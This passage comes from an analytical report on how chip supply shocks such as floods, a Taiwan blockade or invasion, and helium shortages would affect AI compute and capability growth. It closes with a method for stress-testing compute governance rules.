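In September 2013, Backblaze was paying its old price, but that was 1.8 times what the old trend implied. Its cost per gigabyte had fallen 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, or about 26% a year, and at that rate would have reached 2.4 cents by September 2013. The cost fell more slowly afterward, by about 14% a year between 2015 and 2017. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* puts it at 1.4 cents in November 2022, which makes the average decline since September 2013 about 12% a year.

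| Measure | Before the flood | At its worst | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives shipped per quarter | 174 million | 123 million | About a year later |
| Backblaze's cost per gigabyte | 4.4 cents | 6.4 cents | Two years later |
| Yearly fall in that cost | 26% (2009–11) | Cost rose | Still only about 14% in 2015–17 |

*Slowing Moore's Law* tested the idea that research done during the shortage would let prices catch up afterward. In August 2012, a dollar bought 20 gigabytes of disk. The essay assumed that prices would halve every year and predicted 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but the actual figure was 33. The assumed rate was too fast, since DSHR's Blog (2016) puts the usual fall in cost at 30–40% a year. Even that slower rate would have given 41 to 56 gigabytes.

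It is harder to say how much of this the floods caused. According to DSHR's Blog, the slowdown began in 2010, before the floods. Engineers were approaching a physical limit on how small a magnetic bit can be, and the replacement technology was repeatedly delayed. Mergers left only three manufacturers, and the two largest raised their gross margins from around 20% to around 30%. Drive sales had also peaked in 2010. The floods explain the jump in prices and probably much of the two-year delay, but the slower decline after 2013 mostly had other causes. The case therefore gives forecasters good reason not to assume that prices will catch up after a shock, but much less reason to assume that a short shock permanently lowers the growth rate.

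None of the six shocks removed most of the world's leading-edge chip output for years. Other plants kept working each time, and much of the damaged equipment could be repaired or replaced by suppliers still in business. Thai workers could clean a drive-assembly machine, but a leading-edge chip factory would probably have to replace a flooded lithography tool, and ASML has a long queue for new ones. Multiplying the 2011 losses by the ratio of market shares would therefore not realistically estimate the effect of losing Taiwan's chip output.

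### How much AI chip production depends on Taiwan

Taiwan produced virtually all of the advanced chips for leading AI models in August 2025, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). TSMC had begun making 4 nm chips for Nvidia in Arizona, but they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

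Production abroad has grown since then, but TSMC is still building most of its new capacity in Taiwan. In October 2026, the company planned 13 advanced plants there and five or six elsewhere, as 张 reports. TSMC also starts each new process in Taiwan, because the first factories have to work closely with its researchers. It has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but the timing depends on the market, as its chairman said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

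Packaging outside Taiwan is possible. Intel has advanced packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia, and the American firm Amkor has one in South Korea. But Nvidia and the other designers have built their current products around TSMC's methods, so they would need time to redesign and test them.

Factories in Taiwan could also stop without being damaged. The island imports more than 95% of its energy and gets over 40% of its electricity from natural gas. In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published the results of 26 war games about a Chinese blockade. It calculated that without new deliveries, Taiwan's natural gas would last about ten days and its coal about seven weeks.

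A blockade and an invasion would affect a chip forecast differently. If a blockade ended, most chipmaking tools would still be in place, and production could restart within months. An invasion could destroy plants or scatter their staff even if it failed. In 24 earlier CSIS war games about an invasion in 2026, China usually failed to take the island, but every side suffered heavy losses. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about 10% of world output in the first year and a blockade about 5%, with lost chip production a large part of both. A chip scenario also needs a date when production resumes, which depends on how the fighting ends.

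### Forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan

Published forecasts of a Chinese attack are hard to compare because they are about different things. Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the region, told the Senate in March 2021 that the threat could materialize within six years. In January 2023, the US Air Force general Mike Minihan wrote to his officers that his gut told him they would fight China in 2025, which did not happen. A month later, the CIA director said that Xi Jinping had ordered his military to be ready for an invasion by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Forecasters should not treat a target year for readiness as a prediction of war in that year, though it is often reported as one.

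The Atlantic Council, another Washington institute, surveyed several hundred experts in late 2024. About 65% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. That figure is still the share of experts who agreed, rather than the probability of an attack. If those who agreed put the chance of an attack at 55% and the rest put it at 10%, the average estimate would be 39%.

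Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explain why the risk might change from year to year. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to pull decisively ahead, they would have more reason to cut off its chip supply, and would gain most by acting before factories elsewhere could replace Taiwan's. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think politics will matter more than chips, and they see reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about his military's readiness. Their argument supports assuming a higher risk before 2030 than after, though they give no number for either period.

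### Helium, gas and minerals

The 2026 war on Iran tested how well chip makers cope with a helium shortage. Chip factories use helium to carry heat away, and nothing else does this at a reasonable cost. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until Iranian strikes hit one of its gas facilities and the Strait of Hormuz closed. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported in October that the world was still short of helium seven months later.

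Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. It bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, the trade category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). But TSMC's finance chief said that the company had stocks on hand and several suppliers in different regions, and expected no near-term effect on its operations (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

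He seems to have been right. Ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. TSMC's revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $46.7 billion in the third, and the company attributed part of its higher second-quarter profit margin to fuller use of its factories. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing.

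The war raised costs and sent some buyers looking for new suppliers. GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. One of the three companies that supply helium to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chip maker, restricted deliveries. *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) describes how Asian buyers turned to the United States. Chip makers can usually outbid buyers such as party balloon sellers, so they would be among the last to run out of helium.

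Natural gas was another concern, because Taiwan had been getting about a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar. In April, TSMC could cite only a government assurance that supply would be sufficient through at least May. The government was looking for gas in other regions, and TSMC's later results show no sign of a serious power shortage. Taiwan could replace Qatar's gas because ships from elsewhere could still reach the island, which they could not do in a blockade.

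China's mineral export controls have also disrupted buyers more than they have reduced chip output. China began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and exported neither that month. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban a year later. Prices outside China rose, but AI processors consist mostly of silicon, and no leading-edge factory is known to have stopped for lack of either metal. Controls on rare-earth magnets in 2025 did more visible harm, briefly halting production at some car plants, including one of Ford's. Rare earths also go into chipmaking tools, so a long cutoff could slow the construction of new factories well before it stopped existing ones.

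These cases suggest that a forecaster should estimate lost chip output by multiplying a supplier's market share by a factor well below one. The factor depends on inventories, other suppliers and how much chip makers can pay. For helium in 2026, it was close to zero. It would be much higher for TSMC's processors, because buyers have hardly any other source.

### The four scenarios

The scenarios below give yearly shipments of AI computing power in H100-equivalents, scaled so that 2026 equals 1. They are illustrative scenarios for testing rules under very different conditions, not forecasts.

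| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 |
| Long shortage | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Investment fall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sudden loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

**Steady growth** continues the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The first year's growth is achievable if demand holds, since chip designs are still improving and TSMC is adding packaging capacity. The projections for later years look too high. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and says its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. AI companies got around that limit by taking capacity from phones and PCs, but they are running out of capacity to take. The scenario is still useful as an extension of the recent trend, but it belongs near the top of the plausible range.

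In the **long shortage**, shipments grow 50% a year because memory and advanced processors remain scarce. That rate is within the range from the earlier memory calculation, 1.22-fold to 1.87-fold, depending on how much new DRAM capacity goes to HBM. As in 2021, output rises but buyers still can't get enough. The 2029 figure may be too low, because several plants now under construction should be near full output by then. If neither investment nor supply from Taiwan collapses, the most likely path is probably between steady growth and the long shortage.

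The **investment fall** is harsher than any of the three slumps described earlier. If performance per dollar keeps rising 41% a year, shipments of 0.5 in 2027 mean real spending on chips falls by about 65%, compared with 40% for memory in the worst of those slumps. Spending on AI chips could fall further because a handful of companies buy most of them and depend increasingly on borrowed money. The partial recovery in 2029 is cautious compared with the rebound in equipment sales in 2010.

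The timing of that scenario is less plausible than its depth. With shipments growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate at the end of 2026 is about 1.5 times the year's average. Six months at that rate would bring 2027 shipments to about 0.75 times the 2026 total by midyear. Since canceled orders take a few months to show up in shipments, a slump that began in January 2027 would more likely give about 1.2 times the 2026 total in 2027 and 0.5 times in 2028. The scenario puts the low point earlier to test a rule against two full years of low shipments before 2029.

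In the **sudden loss** scenario, nearly all production in Taiwan stops at the start of 2027 and does not resume for two years. Shipments fall to 0.1 a year, about 7% of the rate at the end of 2026. Some of that would come from Huawei, whose chips SMIC makes in mainland China, and some from wafers made in Arizona or South Korea that other firms manage to package. If those firms adapted quickly, 0.1 could be too low for 2028.

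The recovery to 1 in 2029 fits a blockade that ends with the factories intact, because they could reach it by running at only about two-thirds of their late-2026 rate. If the main plants were destroyed, a return to 1 in 2029 would be very optimistic. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a new process, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. Rebuilding with a known process should be faster, but it would need thousands of tools and many of the same engineers. Anyone testing a rule against an invasion should therefore run a second version in which shipments stay at 0.1 to 0.3 in 2029. Those figures are a guess, because no past case gives a better basis.

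Even at 1 in 2029, shipments would be only about one-sixteenth of those under steady growth.

### When to attach probabilities

A regulator can test whether a rule fails in a scenario without knowing how likely the scenario is, but needs the probability to decide whether a fix is worth its cost. If a backup procedure costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm in a sudden loss of supply, it is worth paying for when the chance of that loss is above 2%.

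A probability should refer to a range of outcomes, because shipments will almost certainly not match 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 exactly. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance that 2028 shipments fall below half of the 2026 level. The four scenarios also leave out many possible futures, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

For an event with the same chance p in every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

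1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |

History does not narrow the range much. Since 1993, no event has removed most leading-edge chip output for a year or more. But if the risk had been 8.7% every year, there would still have been a 5% chance of going 33 years without one. The record is therefore evidence against a yearly risk of 10% or more, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 5%. It also comes from a period when China's military was much weaker than it is now.

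The chance of a conflict is also higher than the chance of the sudden-loss scenario, because a conflict might end quickly or leave production partly intact. If the yearly chance of a blockade or invasion is 3%, and half of such conflicts would stop most production for two years, the chance of a sudden loss is 1.5% per year, or 4.4% over three years. Both inputs are assumptions, and stating them separately lets people who disagree with the result see which one they dispute.

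If the forecaster is unsure of the yearly risk p, averaging its possible values first overestimates the risk over several years. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average, 5%, gives a 40% chance of at least one shock in ten years. Calculating the ten-year chance for each value and then averaging gives 35%. This is lower because a high-risk decade may have several shocks but counts only once.

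Shocks are often correlated, so multiplying their probabilities can badly understate the chance of getting both. If two independent shocks each have a 5% chance of occurring in a given year, both occur in 0.25% of years. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, both occur in 2.5% of years, ten times as often. Governments can create this kind of link. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze* that China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10, 2026, when the war had already made helium scarce.

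A Taiwan crisis could link most of the risks in this section. A blockade would cut off the island's gas and helium supplies as well as its chip exports, and China might restrict minerals at the same time. Investors would probably stop lending for data centers without chips, so a sudden loss of supply could lead to a fall in investment. Shipments might then stay below 1 in 2029 even if every factory were working again, because buyers would lack the money.

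## Converting lost chip output into compute and AI capability

Chips that developers already have keep running when shipments of new ones stop. Even in the sudden-loss scenario, which cuts yearly shipments by 90%, the world would have slightly more AI computing power at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026. The shortage nearly stops the growth of computing power, so its effect on AI models depends on how much of their improvement comes from that growth.

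### From shipments to stock

Each year's stock follows from the previous one:

next year's stock = this year's stock × survival rate + next year's shipments

The survival rate is the share of chips still working a year later. As in the scenarios, 2026 shipments equal 1. If shipments had grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, they were 0.4 in 2025, 0.16 in 2024 and so on. The whole series adds up to 1.67, which is the stock at the end of 2026 if no chips have retired. Adding each scenario's shipments gives these year-end stocks:

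| Scenario | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Years behind steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1.67 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 26.0 | – |
| Long shortage | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Investment fall | 1.67 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Sudden loss | 1.67 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The last column is ln(26.0 / stock) / ln 2.5, using the 2029 stock. Under steady growth, the stock would pass 2.9 in about August 2027, 2.4 years earlier than in the sudden-loss scenario.

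Catching up takes longer than that. If 2.5-fold growth resumed after 2029, the stock in the sudden-loss scenario would reach 26.0 around the end of 2032, which is three years late. In the investment-fall scenario, the delay would be slightly longer, about 3.2 years, because shipments in 2029 are lower (0.75 instead of 1).

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That corresponds to 0.67 on the scale used here, so 1 is about 30 million and the stock at the end of 2026 is about 50 million. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. If deliveries suddenly stopped, developers would still be installing the last quarter's chips, so the computing power in use would rise by about 25% before leveling off.

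### How long chips last

If 10% of chips failed each year from 2027, the stock in the sudden-loss scenario would be 2.4 at the end of 2029 instead of 2.9. The stock under steady growth would lose a much smaller share, ending at 24.5, because most of its chips would be new. The delay would grow only from 2.4 to 2.5 years.

Some of the best public failure data come from Meta, which trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times. If every fault had ruined a chip, the yearly failure rate would have been about 9%. Technicians can fix some of these faults, so the rate of permanent failure was probably lower.

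Companies' accounts suggest that servers have useful lives of five to six years. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft depreciated their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving quickly. Chips can run for longer. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80 until 2023, nine years after the chip's launch. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) states that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long-term contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years.

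A fixed lifetime would remove few chips before 2030 because the stock is young. Chips sold in 2023 or earlier make up 6% of the stock at the end of 2026. If every chip lasted exactly six years, the sudden-loss stock would still be about 2.8 at the end of 2029, and with five-year lifetimes it would be 2.6.

Owners also retire many working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but they would have little reason to do that in a shortage. A 10% failure rate is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for three years, although repairs would get harder if the supply of spare parts stopped too.

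### Why the largest training run need not shrink

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 320,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. That is less than 1% of the stock at the end of 2026, so the world would have enough chips for such a run even after two years with hardly any new ones. But many companies own those chips and are using them for other work.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers had at the end of 2025. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together they had about 6.1 million, or less than 40% of the chips in operation.

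A developer can therefore grow by taking over chips that others use now. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belonged to its competitor xAI. If a developer raised its share of the world's stock from 10% to 30% during the first two years of a sudden loss, its computing power would grow 3.4-fold over those two years, because its share would triple and the stock itself would grow by 12%. That is much slower than OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, when its computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

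Developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows only until they hold most of it. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that could grow only as fast as the industry made chips. In the sudden-loss scenario, a single quadrupling would give the two developers about three-quarters of the world's computing power.

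A developer can also move chips between uses. Where figures are available, they show large differences between companies:

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
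| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI collected the dollar figures, which measure spending on computing power. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market filings. Anthropic's come from press reports and are less certain. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that developers report how they allocate their compute, which would make calculations like this much easier to check.

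Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of it at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a figure of one-tenth in one calculation. If research takes half of a developer's compute and final training takes a tenth of that, final training accounts for 5% of the total. The developer could raise that share to 20% by cutting everything else by 16%.

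A developer that took many more chips from customers would lose revenue, unless its competitors were just as short of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic has limited customers' use at peak hours and schedules its training around those hours. When Anthropic introduced the limits, OpenAI said it would double its own usage allowances. If investment fell, weaker demand could free chips from customer use anyway, but the developer would have less money to run them.

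Developers can also use more of a year's compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and thinks runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer that waits can start with better chips and methods but has less time to train before its deadline. In a simple model of this choice, the best training length in years is 1/g, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor in what a month of training achieves. A best length of nine months corresponds to 3.8-fold yearly growth. If a shortage slowed growth to twofold, the best length would rise to about 17 months, though developers may not want to wait that long for a product.

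Developers that already had chips when a shortage began would have a large advantage. Smaller companies can copy the leaders' methods, but Epoch AI doubts that this could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need months to train a model with it.

### What better algorithms add

Algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the chips they have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. The paper combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale to compare models that were never run on the same tests.

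An earlier study led by Ho found that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates that rate with a model that needs 10,000 H100s in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so their estimate is little help in deciding between threefold and sixfold.

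Over three years, the choice of growth rate changes the result by a factor of 8, since threefold annual growth compounds to a factor of 27 and sixfold to 216. That difference is nearly as large as the ninefold gap in stock between steady growth and sudden loss. A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips a shortage would remove could still be wrong about effective compute by a factor of 8.

Part of the dispute is about algorithms whose benefit grows with scale. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), Mixture of Experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If developers discover such a method and then train on a thousand times more compute, the measured gain partly reflects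 the larger scale. In a shortage, they would get less of that gain.

Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure progress every few months, as he suspects they do. In another invented example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with its 2025 methods, a 3.3-fold gain. At the 2025 compute level of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods give a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is modest for one year, but over three years these rates compound to 37-fold and 16-fold. Forecasters should therefore somewhat lower an estimate made while training runs were growing fast before applying it to a shortage.

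If algorithmic progress did continue at its old rate, it would shorten the delay. Assuming steady growth and training compute that grows with the chip stock, effective compute would rise 7.5-fold a year with threefold annual algorithmic progress and 15-fold with sixfold progress. Developers would then make up a ninefold loss of chips in 1.1 or 0.8 years, respectively, instead of 2.4.

### Whether algorithmic progress survives a shortage

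Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. Ryan Greenblatt offers a simple model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

L is research labor, and E is the compute available for research. At the end of 2029, the stock in the sudden-loss scenario is one-ninth of the stock under steady growth. If research gets the same share of the stock in both scenarios and labor is unchanged, software progresses at 9^−0.45 times its baseline rate, or about 37% of it.

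The baseline is progress at that date under steady growth. Research compute in the sudden-loss scenario is 1.7 times higher than at the end of 2026. Progress still slows because improvements get harder to find, and developers have needed more and more experiments to keep up the same rate.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, which would put progress at 52% of baseline. He also considers 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for compute somewhat plausible, which would put it at 22%.

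The shortfall takes time to build up, so the average slowdown is smaller than the final one. In the sudden-loss scenario, software progress falls to 68% of baseline by the end of 2027, 46% by the end of 2028 and 37% by the end of 2029. Averaging the rates at the start and end of each year gives about 1.8 years' worth of progress in three years. The same calculation for the other scenarios gives these delays in effective compute at the end of 2029, in years:

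| Scenario | Delay in chip stock | Algorithms stay on trend | Algorithms slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shortage | 1.2 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.8 |
| Investment fall | 2.2 | 0.7–1.0 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Sudden loss | 2.4 | 0.8–1.1 | 1.6–1.7 |

In each range, the shorter delay assumes sixfold algorithmic progress a year, and the longer delay assumes threefold. The last column may be slightly too pessimistic, because developers who have found fewer improvements still have easier ones left to find.

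A larger worry is that labor may not substitute for compute as easily as the model implies. With Greenblatt's exponents, six times as much labor would fully offset a ninefold shortage of research compute. Economists also use functions that make inputs harder to substitute. In a standard one, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same weights, that shortage would cut progress to 22% of baseline, and even unlimited labor could not raise it above 25%. Greenblatt thinks his formula is closer to the truth, at least for changes of less than about thirtyfold, but nobody has run a large experiment to settle the question.

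### AI systems as research labor

AI systems could provide extra research labor. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

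Doubling overall progress takes much more than double the labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times once the easier improvements are gone. Greenblatt's model gives about 5.3 times, and METR (2026) guesses 3.5 times in a July note. These figures come from models of research, so they do not confirm that researchers work that fast.

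More direct evidence is scarce and mixed. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, while Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 times in April. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomized trial in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the trial compared two AI models on one task, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

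*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. Accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but compute for experiments is different, so METR and Tadepalli could both be right. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage would slow AI progress more than METR's 80% figure suggests.

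AI labor probably can't close the gap between the scenarios, because developers would have AI assistance under steady growth too. To offset a ninefold shortage of chips, developers in the sudden-loss scenario would need six times as much research labor as under steady growth, and they would have weaker models and fewer chips to run them on. If AI systems did all the research and each needed a fixed amount of compute, a ninefold shortage would cut both L and E to a ninth, and progress would fall to 11% of baseline. Developers could reduce this loss by giving research agents priority over customers, but automation would still make research labor depend on chips, whereas human researchers can keep working when chips run short.

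### The compute-slowdown forecast

Whitfill and colleagues assume a much tighter link between chips and capability. They measure capability by an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the agent can complete at a given success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

Their model has two equations:

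Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is compute for experiments. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. Research labor does not appear, because they assume that compute is the bottleneck. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, and F is a power law, then

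growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

with c constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of capability.

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families provide a test of the power law between training compute and time horizon, because training methods stay nearly the same within each family and only the compute varies. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope of about 0.45 means doubling training compute raises the time horizon by about 37%. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, which could indicate diminishing returns.

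The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing costs to 2030, as reported in the press. Converted into operations, the projection shows compute growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. An agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Week-long tasks at 50% would be delayed by only two years, because agents would make more of the necessary progress before the slowdown began. If returns to compute diminish, as there were hints of in the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks also grows to seven years.

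Under this model, the delay in capability equals the delay in chips, so a sudden loss would delay capability by 2.4 years. But the formula describes the long run and omits the transition because research compute has been growing so fast. In a sudden loss, research compute barely grows, so the transition matters. Suppose research compute stays flat for three years, algorithms start out improving 3.5-fold a year, and β is 1. A then rises by the same amount each year and ends up 4.8 times higher, compared with 43 times on trend. Including that gain shortens the delay to about 2.0 years.

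The constant c is the weakest part. Compute, research staff and capability all grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the data cannot separate the effect of compute from that of staff. The test on Llama and Qwen does not resolve this, because it holds algorithms fixed and so cannot show what drives algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added labor as a separate input, halving compute growth reduced capability growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But their calculation assumes that human staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and it does not account for AI systems doing the research.

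Events since November 2025 are evidence against a fixed ratio between compute growth and AI progress. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train is further evidence against the ratio. Tadepalli's argument partly defends the fixed-ratio model, because the model's input is all research compute, not just final training runs. The compute slowdown hasn't happened yet. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so nobody has seen how a leading developer performs when its compute stops growing.

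Forecasts for a sudden loss should therefore use a range of capability delays, from about 0.8 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected to 2.4 years if it depends entirely on compute. Greenblatt's model gives 1.6 to 1.7 years, a reasonable central estimate. The lower end looks less likely than the upper end because developers already spend more on experiments than on final training runs, and they would be unlikely to do so if they could make the same progress without the experiments.

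## Setting up a stress test of a compute rule

A chip shortage that delays AI by a year or two could leave one rule working and make another useless. A stress test shows which by working out how a rule performs when an assumption behind it is false. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the rule's purpose in terms that someone can measure.
2. List the assumptions the rule needs.
3. Mark those that are both necessary and liable to fail.
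4. Choose scenarios in which they fail.
5. Set pass marks before calculating anything.
6. Work out how the rule performs in each scenario.
7. Amend the rule if it fails, and choose signposts that would give warning.

In an invented example, a rule requires every company that sells AI chips to report each sale and its buyer to an international registry from January 2027. The rule is meant to let regulators identify the holders of at least 70% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2029.

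### Finding the assumptions

The second and third steps come from assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. For example, the Army assumed it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but this was unimportant because its operations would have stayed the same without them. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important, because the plan was in serious trouble if they didn't.

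The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's concept for future warfare, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Among the examples the team published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. Readers should therefore ask what would have to be true for each choice in a compute rule to make sense.

To find out what might change, the team told 16 experts to imagine they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now looked like. The questions showed which changes the experts considered plausible and important, without requiring them to predict any. A regulator could run the same exercise with chip experts, asking them to imagine waking up in 2029.

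For the registry, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Necessary? | Liable to fail by 2029? |
|---|---|---|
| Most chips in use in 2029 were sold after 2026 | Yes | Yes, if shipments fall |
| Buyers keep the chips they bought | Yes | Yes, since a shortage encourages resale |
| A few companies sell nearly all AI chips | Yes | Probably not, since new suppliers take years |
| Chips keep getting faster | No | Yes |

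Only the top two need testing. The top one is easy to miss because the rule applies to sales, even though its purpose concerns chips in use.

Assumption-based planning suits a rule that already exists in some detail, and it needs only documents and knowledgeable people. It doesn't measure how badly a rule would fail.

### Five assumptions in American AI policy

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published in early 2025, is a partial example of such a list. The research firm identified five assumptions in US AI policy and described what supported each one, what could break it and what to watch. Nearly two years later, their record is mixed:

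| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip controls will throttle China's chip production and widen the US lead | Partly held |
| Controls can contain Chinese AI competition to its home market | Failed for AI models |
| The US can use its dominance in chips and cloud services to make other countries dependent | Unclear, since the main policy was dropped |
| The US can protect its investment in leading models from free-riding | Mixed |
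| Energy demand will grow with AI demand and require a surge in power supply | Held so far |

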